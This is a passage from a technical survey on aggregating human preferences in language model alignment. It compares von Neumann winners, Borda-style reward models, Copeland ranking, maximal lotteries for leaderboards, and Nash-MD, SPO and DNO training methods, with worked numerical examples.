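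Xu and colleagues found a similar result when they compared 20 whole models on their average win rates. There was no strict cycle when the judge saw each pair of responses in both orders. When they called the judge only once per pair, with the order chosen at random, a cycle appeared: Qwen1.5-72B-Chat beat Yi-34B-Chat, which beat Claude 3 Opus, which beat Qwen. This cycle was probably noise, since it disappeared with more careful measurement.

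When the judge was asked to reason before deciding, the number of instructions with stable verdicts rose from 217 to 301, but the number with strict cycles doubled to 47. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) found in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* that reasoning pushes a judge towards near-certain verdicts, which may explain the increase in cycles. If the judge is almost certain of A in one order and of B in the other, the average is close to one half, and a tiny difference decides the winner.

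A verdict that changes with the order of the responses can still be informative. When Wang, Zhang and Choi let Llama-3.1-8B declare ties, its accuracy on a standard test was 56.7% if they picked a verdict for each order and then combined the two, and 73.1% if they averaged the probabilities across both orders before picking a verdict.

This makes it hard to interpret the much higher figure of 67.96% non-transitivity for the judge Qwen2.5-Max in *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025). *ELSPR* measures the share of responses that belong to any cyclic group, and treats a verdict that changes with the order as a tie. If A beats B, B beats C, and the verdict on A and C depends on the order, all three responses count as non-transitive. The figure cannot be compared with the 2.86% above, which is the share of instructions with a strict cycle.

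Yu and colleagues treat cycles as errors and remove the comparisons that cause them before training a new judge. That makes sense if the cycles come from position bias, but it would erase a real disagreement like the one about the sky.

Strict cycles were uncommon in these tests, though both judges are now several generations old. They were most frequent for GPT-4-Turbo when the models were closely matched, so they may be more common late in training, when a policy mostly competes with responses about as good as its own. A cycle matters less when its majorities are small. If each response beats the next with 51% of the votes, a policy that always gives the same response loses to its strongest opponent by only 51 to 49.

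### Changing the payoff

Win-rate dominance treats the preference probability itself as the payoff in the game between policies. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, ask what happens if we transform it first. They apply a function Ψ to each preference probability and solve

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \pi'}\big[\Psi\big(P(y \succ y' \mid x)\big)\big].$$

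A method is *Condorcet consistent* if it always gives the Condorcet winner when there is one, and *Smith consistent* if it never leaves the Smith set. Assuming no ties, and for the last two rows that Ψ has no jump at one half, the exact conditions are:

| Property | Condition on Ψ |
|---|---|
| Condorcet consistent | Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(½) when t is above ½, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(½) when t is below ½ |
| Condorcet consistent, and mixed when there is no Condorcet winner | The same, and Ψ(t) + Ψ(1−t) ≥ 2Ψ(½) |
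| Smith consistent | The same, but with Ψ(t) + Ψ(1−t) = 2Ψ(½) |

Condorcet consistency requires only that Ψ keep wins and losses on the correct sides of its value at one half; Ψ doesn't have to be increasing. Smith consistency also requires that a win by some margin raise the payoff exactly as much as a loss by the same margin lowers it. The plain win rate meets this condition, and so does the logarithm of the odds, log(t/(1−t)). Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log odds equal the difference in reward, so this payoff extends the usual RLHF objective to preferences that contain cycles.

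Replacing the win rate t with Ψ(t) = √t can produce a solution that loses to every other response. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 90% of the time, and all three beat D 55% of the time. With the plain win rate, the solution mixes A, B and C equally. With the square root, the solution is always to answer D. D's worst payoff is √0.45 ≈ 0.67, and the equal mixture's is (√0.9 + √0.5 + √0.1)/3 ≈ 0.66. The square root penalises a heavy defeat more than it rewards an equally heavy victory, so it favours a response that always loses narrowly.

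These conditions also apply to errors in a learned preference model, since we can treat its output as a transformation of the true preference probability. The model can get the margins wrong and still lead to the Condorcet winner, provided it predicts the correct majority preference for every pair and gives a response a probability of one half against itself. For Smith consistency, its predictions for the two orders of each pair must also sum to one. Shi and colleagues note that several preference models in use don't guarantee this. Averaging each prediction with one minus the prediction for the reverse order would ensure it.

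### Why no payoff reproduces a chosen spread

Some researchers want a policy's answers to reflect how opinion is divided. If 60% of people prefer A to B, such a policy would answer A 60% of the time, whereas the von Neumann winner always answers A. When preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the *preference-matching* policy gives each response a probability proportional to exp(r), where r is its reward. Shi and colleagues prove that no smooth choice of Ψ makes this policy the unique solution in every case.

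Under the Bradley–Terry model, the preference probability for two responses depends only on the ratio u of their target probabilities. The payoff between two different responses is therefore a function f(u), and the payoff when both sides give the same response is a constant. Neither f nor the constant may depend on the number of possible responses or on the target.

For the target policy to be the only solution, it must earn the same payoff whichever response the opponent gives. Requiring this for every possible target leaves only functions of the form

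$$f(u) = a + b\log u + \frac{c}{u}.$$

The payoff can't include the logarithm, because that would make it depend on the opponent's choice. The term c/u can balance out only if the payoff for identical responses changes with the number of possible responses, which would break the rules. That leaves only the constant a, but if every comparison has the same payoff, every policy is a solution and the target is no longer unique.

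Shi and colleagues give an example of a payoff that matches the target by using the number of possible responses. For a language model, however, this is the number of all possible strings, which is enormous and usually unknown. The theorem also doesn't cover games with a KL penalty. In ordinary RLHF, this penalty can make the policy match the target. With τ = 1 and a starting model that gives every response the same probability, the optimal policy is exactly proportional to exp(r).

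### The complaint after the draw

When the von Neumann winner is mixed and there are no ties, then for any response it gives, a majority would prefer some other response. In the example about the sky, if the policy gives the one-sentence answer, two of the three raters would rather have had the full page. They see only the answer they got, so it may not reassure them that the policy as a whole was unbeaten before the draw.

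A defender of the mixed policy can reply that, without a Condorcet winner, a majority of raters will prefer another answer to whichever one they are given, so switching answers would not help. If the raters exchange a one-sentence answer for a page, a majority will want to exchange the page for a paragraph, and then the paragraph for the sentence. A policy that always gives the sentence has this problem every time, and would lose two times out of three to a competitor that always gives the page. No competitor can do better than tie with an equal mixture of the three answers.

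This reply assumes that the competitor chooses its response without seeing ours. If we instead judge each answer after it is drawn, by the size of the largest majority that prefers another answer, a fixed choice can do better than the mixture. In the earlier example with majorities of 60%, 70% and 80%, always answering B leaves 60% of raters preferring another answer. For the von Neumann winner the average is about 68%, because it answers A a third of the time, and 80% of raters prefer C to A.

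The case for a mixed policy is therefore strongest when a model answers the same kind of question many times and competing policies can be adapted to its usual answers. It is weaker when someone asks once and acts on the answer.

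## Winning on average: reward models and fixed opponents

Ordinary RLHF also implicitly relies on a win rate, but against different opponents. A von Neumann winner must win at least half the time against every policy, whereas a reward model ranks responses by how often they beat the other candidates in its training data.

Fix a prompt, and let D be the pool from which developers draw the responses that raters compare. The pool usually consists of answers from the model as it was before RLHF. The *Borda score* of a response y is its average chance of beating a candidate from this pool:

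$$B(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\big[P(y \succ z)\big].$$

The name comes from Jean-Charles de Borda, whose eighteenth-century voting rule gives a candidate one point for each rival that a voter ranks below it.

### Why reward models rank by Borda score

Suppose that developers have unlimited comparisons and that the reward model can give each response any score at all. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model then means choosing the scores r that maximise

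$$\mathbb{E}_{y, z \sim D}\big[P(y \succ z)\,\log \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big)\big].$$

If we raise the score of one response y slightly and leave the others alone, this quantity changes at the rate

$$D(y)\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\big[P(y \succ z) - \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big)\big].$$

Inside the brackets is the real preference probability minus the one the scores predict. If y wins more often than its score predicts, a higher score improves the fit, and if it wins less often, a lower score does. At the best fit neither change helps, so for every response in the pool

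$$B(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\big[\sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big)\big].$$

The scores therefore predict each response's average win rate correctly, even if they get individual pairs wrong. The right side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response, so one response has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

Halpern and colleagues trace this equation back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who found it before Bradley and Terry. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, apply the result to RLHF. They add a small penalty on large scores, because a response that won every comparison would otherwise get an infinite score, and they show that the ranking stays the same. In a simulation, their fitted scores closely followed the Borda scores, even where the Borda scores differed from the responses' average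 utility.

Real reward models compute a response's score from a list of features, so two responses with the same features get the same score. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, point out that adding features lets the model tell more responses apart but also introduces more preference cycles that no set of scores can fit. On three datasets of real preferences, they often got the best fit with an intermediate number of features. This probably reflects limited data or imperfect training, because with unlimited data and perfect training, the model could leave extra features unused and fit at least as well as before. Without such limits, a reward model would approach the Borda ranking.

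### A Condorcet winner in second place

Suppose raters prefer A to B 51% of the time, A to C 51% of the time and B to C 99% of the time. A is the Condorcet winner, so the von Neumann winner always gives A. But a reward model trained on evenly sampled pairs puts B first:

| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average against the other two | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0 |
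| B | 0.49 | – | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| C | 0.49 | 0.01 | – | 0.25 | −0.78 |

Only differences in reward matter, so the table sets A's reward to zero. To account for B's near-certain win over C, the fit has to give B a much higher reward than C. A is almost evenly matched with both, so its reward falls between theirs. The fitted rewards predict that B beats A 67% of the time, but the real figure is 49%. RLHF then magnifies the error. If A and B start out equally likely and the KL penalty has weight τ = 0.1, B becomes about a thousand times as likely as A.

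The result depends on how common C is in the pool. Compared with A, B does 0.48 better against C but 0.01 worse against both A and B. If C makes up a share c of the pool, A has the higher Borda score only when

$$0.01\,(1 - c) > 0.48\,c,$$

which means that c must be below about 2%. It makes no difference how A and B divide the rest. A developer could therefore reverse the ranking of A and B by removing C from the comparisons, without any rater changing their mind. Adding near-copies of C would have the opposite effect.

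Munos and colleagues prove that the fitted rewards change with the pool whenever the Bradley–Terry model cannot reproduce the preferences exactly. A model that predicts each pairwise preference directly doesn't have this problem if it has enough data, because it can learn the probability that A is preferred to B without reference to C.

The pool also goes out of date during training. If the original model produces C a tenth of the time, the first reward model ranks B first, and RLHF makes C rare. If a developer then collected new comparisons from the improved model, C might appear in less than 2% of them, and the next reward model would rank A first.

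### Should A or B come first?

In *Sparse Dueling Bandits* (2015), Jamieson, Katariya and colleagues discuss almost the same example, with T-shirt designs instead of responses. They think B should clearly win because it is only just behind A and far ahead of everything else, while A is barely ahead of anything. They add that measurement errors are less likely to change B's position. It takes nearly 10,000 votes on a pair to distinguish 51% from an even split with the usual 95% confidence. With 1,000 votes, the wrong option would get the majority about a quarter of the time. B's lead in the average would survive errors of this size. A Borda winner also exists even when majority preferences form a cycle, an advantage that *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (2026) also notes.

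The percentages also imply that, if each rater has a consistent ranking, at least 50% of raters rank A first and at least 48% rank it last, while no more than 1% rank B last. This makes B a compromise between raters who disagree sharply about A. Halpern and colleagues describe this as typical of Borda's rule, which favours responses that most people find acceptable. Critics object that the rule rewards blandness.

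Whether the compromise is better here depends on what C is. If C is a rude refusal, then 49% of raters would rather get a refusal than A. That is good evidence that A serves them very badly, so B looks like the better choice. But C could also be a copy of B with a typing error. Nearly everyone would prefer B to C, and those who prefer B to A would also prefer C to A, so the percentages would be the same. C then adds no information about A, and B comes first under Borda's rule only because the pool contains a flawed copy of it. Both rules use only the percentages, so Borda's rule chooses B in both cases and the von Neumann winner is A in both.

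B falls only slightly short of win-rate dominance, because its worst win rate is 49%. In other examples, the response with the highest Borda score can fall much further short. Suppose A beat both B and C 90% of the time, and B still beat C 99% of the time. B would have a higher Borda score than A once C made up more than about 82% of the pool, which could happen on a hard prompt where the original model usually fails. RLHF would then favour B, even though nine out of ten raters consider it worse than A. That choice is hard to defend unless the minority's objection to A is very serious.

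*Copeland Dueling Bandits* (2015) gives some idea of how often the two rules disagree. It compared several definitions of the best option, using many tables of preferences between methods for ranking search results. The Borda winner was among the options used by the von Neumann winner in about 78% of cases. The figure could be quite different for chatbot answers.

### One vote per comparison

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, offer an explanation for why RLHF works as well as it does even though a reward model can rank a Condorcet winner second. Developers usually collect only one vote on each pair of responses. If raters compare every pair exactly once, each observed preference is either 0 or 1, and a response's Borda score depends only on how many comparisons it won. Xiao and colleagues prove that the reward model then always gives the highest score to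 a Condorcet winner, if the data contain one, because that response won all its comparisons.

However, a Condorcet winner in the data may not be one in the population. If three independent raters each cast one vote in the example above, A wins both of its comparisons only 26% of the time, B wins both of its own 49% of the time, and the votes form a cycle the other 25%. If a single labeller ranks all the responses to a prompt, as with InstructGPT, the reward model recovers that one person's ranking.

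The theorem also treats each prompt separately. A network that learns from many similar prompts will tend to average the votes on them, and that average depends on the underlying percentages, which brings back the Borda ranking. The theorem therefore only partly explains RLHF's success. Agreement among raters may matter more, since on many prompts they largely agree and the same response wins under either rule.

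Xiao and colleagues call the agreement with majority preferences "largely incidental", a by-product of the cost of labels. They recommend that developers who can afford several votes per pair keep only the majority's choice. The reward model then ranks responses by the number of rivals they beat, which voting theorists call the *Copeland rule*. A would come first with two wins. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers already keep only the majority's choice.

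The change has two drawbacks. A majority of 51% now counts as much as one of 99%, so a small error in a close vote can change the ranking. And when three responses form a cycle, each beats one of the others, so all three get the same reward if pairs are sampled evenly. RLHF then leaves their relative probabilities as they were in the original model, whereas in the von Neumann winner they depend on the sizes of the majorities.

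### When average reward and win rate agree

If the Bradley–Terry model is correct, a response with a higher score does better against every opponent, so the pool of opponents doesn't affect the ranking. The highest-scoring response is both the Borda winner and the Condorcet winner. If any policy is allowed, training on rewards and training for win-rate dominance both lead to a policy that always gives this response. Zhang and Ranganath prove that maximising any increasing function of the preference probability, against any opponent, also leads to this policy.

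The two targets can still differ when the choice of policies is limited. Suppose a small model has to use one style for all prompts. In a cautious style, its responses always score 1. In a bold style, they score 10 on one prompt in five and 0 on the others, so the average is 2. RLHF without a KL penalty would choose the bold style because of its higher average. But if the Bradley–Terry model is correct, the cautious style wins

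$$0.8 \times \sigma(1) + 0.2 \times \sigma(-9) \approx 0.58$$

of its comparisons with the bold one. The targets differ because a preference probability can't go above one. A lead of three points already wins 95% of comparisons, so a lead of nine points adds at most another 5%, although it adds three times as much to the average score.

Munos and colleagues give a similar example with a much smaller margin. Three responses have scores of 0, log 9 and log 2, and the policy must give the first exactly twice as often as the second. The policy with the highest average reward never gives the third response. A policy that always gives the third response has a slightly lower average reward, but it wins 50 out of 99 comparisons against the first policy. They note that a KL penalty can act as a softer version of this restriction, so the targets may differ in ordinary training too.

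These examples don't show which target is better. In the Bradley–Terry model, raters almost always choose a response that scores 10 over one that scores 1, but the scores don't measure how much more they benefit from it.

### Is win rate the only evaluation that matters?

Zhang and Ranganath argue that it is, as long as preference data are all we have. They consider evaluations that take a policy, an opponent, a mix of prompts and the raters' preference probabilities, and return a single number. Their theorem has four premises:

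1. When there is one prompt and one fixed response per side, the evaluation is a strictly increasing function h of the preference probability.
2. The evaluation of a mixture of two policies is the average of their separate evaluations, weighted by their shares in the mixture.
3. The same rule applies to a mixture of two sets of prompts.
4. The same rule applies to a mixture of two opponents.

The averaging rules let us break down any evaluation into cases with one prompt and one response per side, and the function h gives the value of each case. The evaluation must therefore have the form

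$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \pi'}\big[h\big(P(y \succ y' \mid x)\big)\big].$$

With h(t) = t, this is the ordinary win rate.

The premise about single responses is hard to object to, because without it an evaluation could favour a policy for giving the answer that raters reject. The premise about mixtures of policies is much more demanding. It rules out every evaluation that depends on the policy as a whole, including the one behind win-rate dominance, which judges a policy by its lowest win rate against any opponent. In the earlier cycle with majorities of 60%, 70% and 80%, the von Neumann winner has a lowest win rate of 0.5, although none of the three responses it mixes has one above 0.4. A weighted average of the responses' lowest win rates could not exceed 0.4. So the theorem supports using win rates to compare two given policies, but choosing the policy whose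 lowest win rate is highest needs a separate argument, such as that competitors can adapt to a policy's weaknesses.

The theorem also leaves the opponent and the function h open, and both can change the result. In the example with A, B and C, A does better than B against an opponent that always gives B, but worse against one that always gives C. The choice of h matters too. Suppose the opponent gives two responses equally often. Policy 1 beats each response 60% of the time, while policy 2 beats the first response 99% of the time and the second 15%. Policy 1 has the higher win rate, 60% against 57%. But if h is the logarithm of the odds, policy 2 has the higher average, 1.43 against 0.41. Ordinary RLHF in effect uses this h, because it assumes the Bradley–Terry model.

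Zhang and Ranganath also tested how much such choices matter in training. They fine-tuned Pythia-2.8b, a small open model, on two collections of comparisons. For each collection they trained a judge model, relabelled all the comparisons with it, and used it to measure win rates against the starting model, so they knew the standard exactly. They varied the function h, the weight of the KL penalty and the source of the preference probabilities.

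None of the three functions tested was consistently best. RLHF won between 55% and 70% of comparisons with the starting model, less than its objective should allow. Errors in the reward model don't seem to be the reason, because the results were worse in all eight settings when the judge supplied the preference probabilities. Across all methods, 19 of the 72 combinations of settings produced a model that lost to its starting model. The win rate depended mainly on how far training reduced each method's loss.

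Direct preference optimisation trained more easily, but Zhang and Ranganath show that its loss can improve while the win rate falls. The loss covers only the stored pairs of responses, and the model may become more likely to give bad responses outside those pairs. Larger models may train more reliably than the one in these experiments. Still, the results suggest that a theoretical advantage of one target over another can easily disappear in training.

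### A high win rate is not dominance

Developers can raise a model's win rate against a fixed opponent without any training. In *best-of-n sampling*, the model writes n responses and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. Suppose that raters share one ranking without ties and that the reward model reproduces it. We compare the pick with a single response from the same model. All n + 1 responses come from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the best. The pick therefore wins with probability

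$$\frac{n}{n+1}.$$

Best-of-n sampling needs only four samples to reach a win rate of 80% against the original model, and 99 samples to reach 99%. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* proves that, with a well-chosen n, the method is essentially optimal for this win rate. The proof allows for an imperfect reward model. The choice of n then matters because, with too many samples, the method starts to pick responses that have high scores only by mistake.

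A policy that beats the original model in 99% of comparisons can still lose two-thirds of its comparisons with another policy. If one policy picks the best of 2n responses from the original model and another picks the best of n, the best of all 3n responses belongs to the first policy two times in three, whatever n is. So the best of 198 responses beats the best of 99 in two-thirds of comparisons. Against a single response from the original model, however, their win rates are 99.5% and 99%, a difference too small to detect reliably with a few hundred prompts.

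When there are ties, even a dominant policy may have a modest win rate. Suppose a model has two equally likely responses, and every rater prefers the same one. A policy that always gives the better response wins half of its comparisons with the original model and ties the other half. Counting ties as half a win, its win rate is 75%, the highest any policy can reach. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) includes an example with the same upper limit. An unbeaten policy can therefore have a lower win rate than a policy that scores 99% against a fixed opponent but loses to another policy two times in three.

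Benchmarks use a fixed opponent because testing all pairs of models would cost too much. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) tried 22 different opponents on Arena-Hard-v2.0, a benchmark that uses a model as judge. The choice of opponent affected the results about as much as the choice of judge. The strongest and weakest models made poor opponents because they beat or lost to almost every other model, which revealed little about how those other models compared. The paper also found that benchmarks of the usual size have too few prompts to separate closely matched models.

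A middling opponent gives a better ranking, but that ranking may still not predict how two other models would do against each other. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo tied with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. If results against GPT-4o were enough to predict results against other models, GPT-4-Turbo should also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%. Differences of this size could change the order of closely matched models even if no developer had tailored a model to the benchmark. To show that a model is unbeaten, a developer would have to look for the opponent that does best against it.

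### Evaluating models with maximal lotteries

For its leaderboard, LMArena has users vote for the better of two models' answers, then fits one Bradley–Terry score to each model. A model that beats every other can therefore come second, as A does in the example above. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, consider replacing the scores with a maximal lottery over the models, which is the von Neumann winner among those on the list. The models that the lottery gives positive probability form a top tier, and the method does not rank the rest.

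When Khalaf and colleagues pooled the votes in LMArena's public data, this top tier consisted only of Gemini 2.5 Pro. But users who wrote in different languages often disagreed. For each of the five most disputed pairs of models, two randomly chosen language groups had opposite preferences 42% to 47% of the time. The pooled result therefore depends on how many votes come from each group, just as a Borda score depends on the pool of responses.

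An example from the paper shows how sensitive the lottery can be to small changes in the mix of voters. English-speaking and Spanish-speaking users both prefer model 1 to model 2, and model 2 to model 3, 80% of the time. English speakers also prefer model 1 to model 3 80% of the time, but Spanish speakers prefer model 3 to model 1 by the same margin. If English speakers cast 51% of the votes, model 1 is the Condorcet winner and gets all the probability. If they cast 49%, there is a cycle, and models 1 and 3 get just under half each. The change barely affects the pooled win rates, since models 1 and 3 are almost tied overall, but it affects each group a lot. English speakers go from always getting their favorite model to getting it about half the time.

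Khalaf and colleagues therefore propose *robust lotteries*, which maximise the lowest win rate over a range of possible mixes of users. In its most cautious form, the robust lottery for LMArena split the probability among Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4. On votes held back for testing, greater caution raised the win rate in the worst-served language groups and lowered it slightly in the best-served ones. The robust lottery also loses win-rate dominance on the pooled votes, where always choosing Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only unbeaten option. At least one model on the list must therefore beat the four-model mixture.

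## Training towards an unbeaten policy

The full set of possible responses is too large for linear programming, so training methods approach the von Neumann winner in small steps. They compare some of the model's responses with an opponent's and make the winning responses more likely. The methods differ mainly in which opponent they use.

### Nash-MD step by step

Munos and colleagues call the general approach Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) and their own algorithm Nash-MD. MD stands for mirror descent, an optimisation method that keeps each new policy close to the one before.

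The first step is to train a preference model, which reads a prompt and two responses and returns the probability that a rater prefers the first. Munos and colleagues started with a language model, asked it which of two summaries was better, and trained it on about 93,000 human comparisons. On test pairs it agreed with the human choice about 78% of the time, against 76% for a reward model of the same size. Training of the policy then repeats four steps:

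1. Draw a prompt x and a response y from the current policy π.
2. Draw a second response y′ from the opponent, which is a mixture of the current policy and the starting model.
3. Ask the preference model for P(y ≻ y′ | x).
4. Adjust the network to make y more likely if the following number is positive, and less likely if it is negative:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) \;-\; \tfrac12 \;-\; \tau \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

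Suppose the preference probability is 0.7, and the current policy produces y twenty times as often as the starting model did. With τ = 0.008, the value used in the experiments, the penalty is about 0.02 and the result is 0.18, so y becomes more likely. With τ = 0.1, the penalty would be 0.30, and y would become less likely even though it usually wins. In ordinary RLHF a response's reward is fixed, but here it falls as the opponent improves.

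The opponent is a geometric mixture, which multiplies powers of the two probabilities:

$$\pi'(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi(y \mid x)^{1-\beta}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\beta}.$$

If the current policy gives a response 90% of the time and the starting model gave it 10% of the time, a mixture with β = 0.125 gives it 84% of the time. With β = 0 the policy plays against itself, and with β = 1 it plays against the starting model. Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so Munos and colleagues mix the two models' scores for each next token. This produces a somewhat different distribution from mixing whole responses, and they do not determine how large the difference is.

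The summarisation test mentioned earlier included one model for each of several values of β, with PaLM 2 Large as the judge. The last column below gives each model's worst result against any of the other 13.

| Weight β of the starting model | Win rate against the RLHF model | Lowest win rate against any other model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 48.9% | 40.8% |
| 0.125 | 59.8% | 53.0% |
| 0.25 | 51.9% | 42.5% |
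| 0.375 | 56.1% | 47.0% |
| 0.5 | 50.1% | 36.9% |
| 0.625 | 43.6% | 36.2% |
| 0.75 | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| 1 (starting model only) | 14.8% | 14.8% |

Mixing a little of the starting model into the opponent seems to help, while mixing in a lot clearly hurts. But the model with β = 0.25 did worse than the models with the next lower and next higher values, so chance in training may change results by several points, and the best model's lead over RLHF may be partly luck. Munos and colleagues do not claim that their method is better than RLHF, because the two relied on different learned models of the raters. The experiment is now mostly of historical interest. It covers a single task, and its policies were smaller than the three-billion-parameter preference model.

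### The average policy and the last one

When preferences form a cycle, a policy that keeps improving against its latest opponent can keep cycling through the same responses. An old method called *fictitious play* can still reach the target by making each new policy the best reply to the average of all earlier policies. In the example where A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 70% and C beats A 80%, each new policy gives a single response, so it loses to some other policy, and the latest policy never converges. But over many rounds, the shares of A, B and C in the average policy approach 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, which is the von Neumann winner.

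Self-play preference optimisation (SPO), the method of Swamy and colleagues, has a guarantee of this kind. The model writes several responses to a prompt, a preference model compares every pair, and each response's reward is its share of wins. A response that beats three of the four others gets 0.75. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the model to increase these rewards. The proof requires the algorithm to have *no regret*, which means that over many rounds it does almost as well on average as the best fixed policy. The average of all its policies then approaches a von Neumann winner. Swamy and colleagues tested SPO on simulated control tasks, not on language. When they created a cycle of preferences by combining groups of raters who disagreed, SPO came close to the mixed solution, but training with a reward model always produced a policy that made one fixed choice.

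To deploy the average policy, a developer would have to keep every saved network and pick one at random for each answer. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (2025) describes the storage and computation required as enormous. Averaging the networks' parameters requires less of both, but the resulting network may not give answers with the same probabilities as the average policy. Munos and colleagues tried four models based on this idea, which won only 27% to 45% of comparisons with the best Nash-MD model.

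Developers would therefore prefer *last-iterate convergence*, where the final network itself approaches the solution. Nash-MD has this property, at least when it can set the probability of each response separately. Its pull towards the starting model damps the circling, but also changes the solution the algorithm converges to. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes that such algorithms need careful, conservative updates.

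### The weaker guarantee under a KL penalty

Nash-MD solves a game in which both players pay for moving away from the starting model. Write KL(π) for a policy's average KL divergence from that model. The first player's payoff is

$$W(\pi,\pi') \;-\; \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi) \;+\; \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi').$$

This *regularised game* has exactly one equilibrium, π*. Its payoff against any other policy is at least one half, but the payoff now includes the penalties. Moving them to the other side leaves this guarantee for the win rate:

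$$W(\pi^*,\pi) \;\ge\; \tfrac12 \;+\; \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*) \;-\; \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi).$$

A policy further from the starting model than π* may therefore beat it. The penalty in effect restricts the alternatives to policies no further away than π*, and among these π* has win-rate dominance.

The question about boiling an egg shows how much this can matter. Raters prefer the short answer 80% of the time, so the von Neumann winner always gives it. Suppose the starting model gives it only 10% of the time. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, give an equation for the regularised equilibrium that is equivalent to

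$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(P(y \succ \pi^* \mid x)/\tau\big),$$

where P(y ≻ π* | x) is the win rate of y against π* itself. This is the RLHF solution with a win rate in place of the reward. The short answer's win rate is 0.3 higher than the long one's against any mixture of the two, so training multiplies its odds by exp(0.3/τ). With τ = 0.1 that is a factor of about 20, and π* gives the short answer 69% of the time. It wins only 41% of comparisons with a policy that always gives the short answer. The formula above guarantees 37%.

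With τ = 0.01 the policy would give the short answer practically every time. But a small τ does not help with responses that the starting model hardly ever gives. Against an opponent that always gives one response y, the guarantee can be as low as

$$\tfrac12 - \tau \log\frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

For a response that the starting model gives one time in a million, this bound is 0.39 when τ = 0.008. For a long and unusual response, whose probability is the product of hundreds of token probabilities, the bound can easily fall below zero, and then it guarantees nothing.

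In return, the penalty makes the solution unique. If two responses tie with each other and beat everything else, the regularised equilibrium keeps them in the same proportions as the starting model. As in ordinary RLHF, the penalty also keeps the policy near responses for which the learned model is reliable. *Unregularized Linear Convergence* studies training without the penalty and reports fast convergence for games in which some equilibrium gives every response a positive probability. That condition fails whenever a prompt has a Condorcet winner, or even one response outside the Smith set.

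A small τ also makes the equilibrium harder to reach. Munos and colleagues prove that after T exact updates the KL divergence between π* and the current policy is at most

$$\frac{8}{\tau^2\,(T+1)}.$$

With τ = 0.1 this bound falls below 1 after 800 updates, but with τ = 0.008 it takes 125,000. Actual progress may be much faster than the bound suggests. The version for neural networks also differs from the proof in two ways. It takes a single small step at each update, whereas the proof solves each update completely. It also keeps the starting model's weight in the opponent constant, while in the proof that weight shrinks towards zero and is below 1% after 200 updates.

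### Direct Nash Optimization

Rosset and colleagues proposed *Direct Nash Optimization* (DNO) in 2024 as a way to avoid reinforcement learning. In the exact version, the score r_t(x, y) of a response in round t is its win rate against the current policy π_t. The next policy is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r_t(x,y)/\eta\big),$$

where η controls the size of the step. The network learns these probabilities from pairs of responses, much as in direct preference optimisation (DPO). Each exact update wins at least half of its comparisons with the policy before it, but that doesn't prevent the sequence from following a cycle. As with SPO, the guarantee concerns the average of all the policies.

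Computing each response's win rate against the current policy would take many comparisons, so Rosset and colleagues also designed a practical version. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) re-implemented it in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, with runs that all date from 2024. In each round, the model writes five responses to every prompt. GPT-4o adds a sixth and rates all six in a single query, on a scale from 0 to 6. The procedure pairs responses that scored at least 5 with responses to the same prompt that scored at least two points lower, or one point lower if the model's own response beat GPT-4o's. The model then trains on these pairs and some from earlier rounds with the DPO loss, and the next round starts from the trained model.

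Tsai and colleagues ran three rounds on two small open models, using about 64,000 prompts in total. They compared the models' answers with GPT-4o's on AlpacaEval 2.0, and GPT-4o was also the judge. The *length-controlled* win rate is a statistical estimate meant to remove the effect of the judge's preference for long answers.

| Model | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average answer length (characters) |
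|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before | 31.7% | 35.5% | 2,237 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after | 45.3% | 48.3% | 3,786 |
| Mistral 7B, before | 6.8% | 5.5% | 1,375 |
| Mistral 7B, after | 18.4% | 18.5% | 7,506 |

Both models improved by much more than the sampling error of the test. The trained Llama model won 388 comparisons with GPT-4o, lost 416 and tied one, a result too close to distinguish from an even match. It also scored higher than Llama 3.1 70B, a model nearly nine times its size, though the two were never compared directly.

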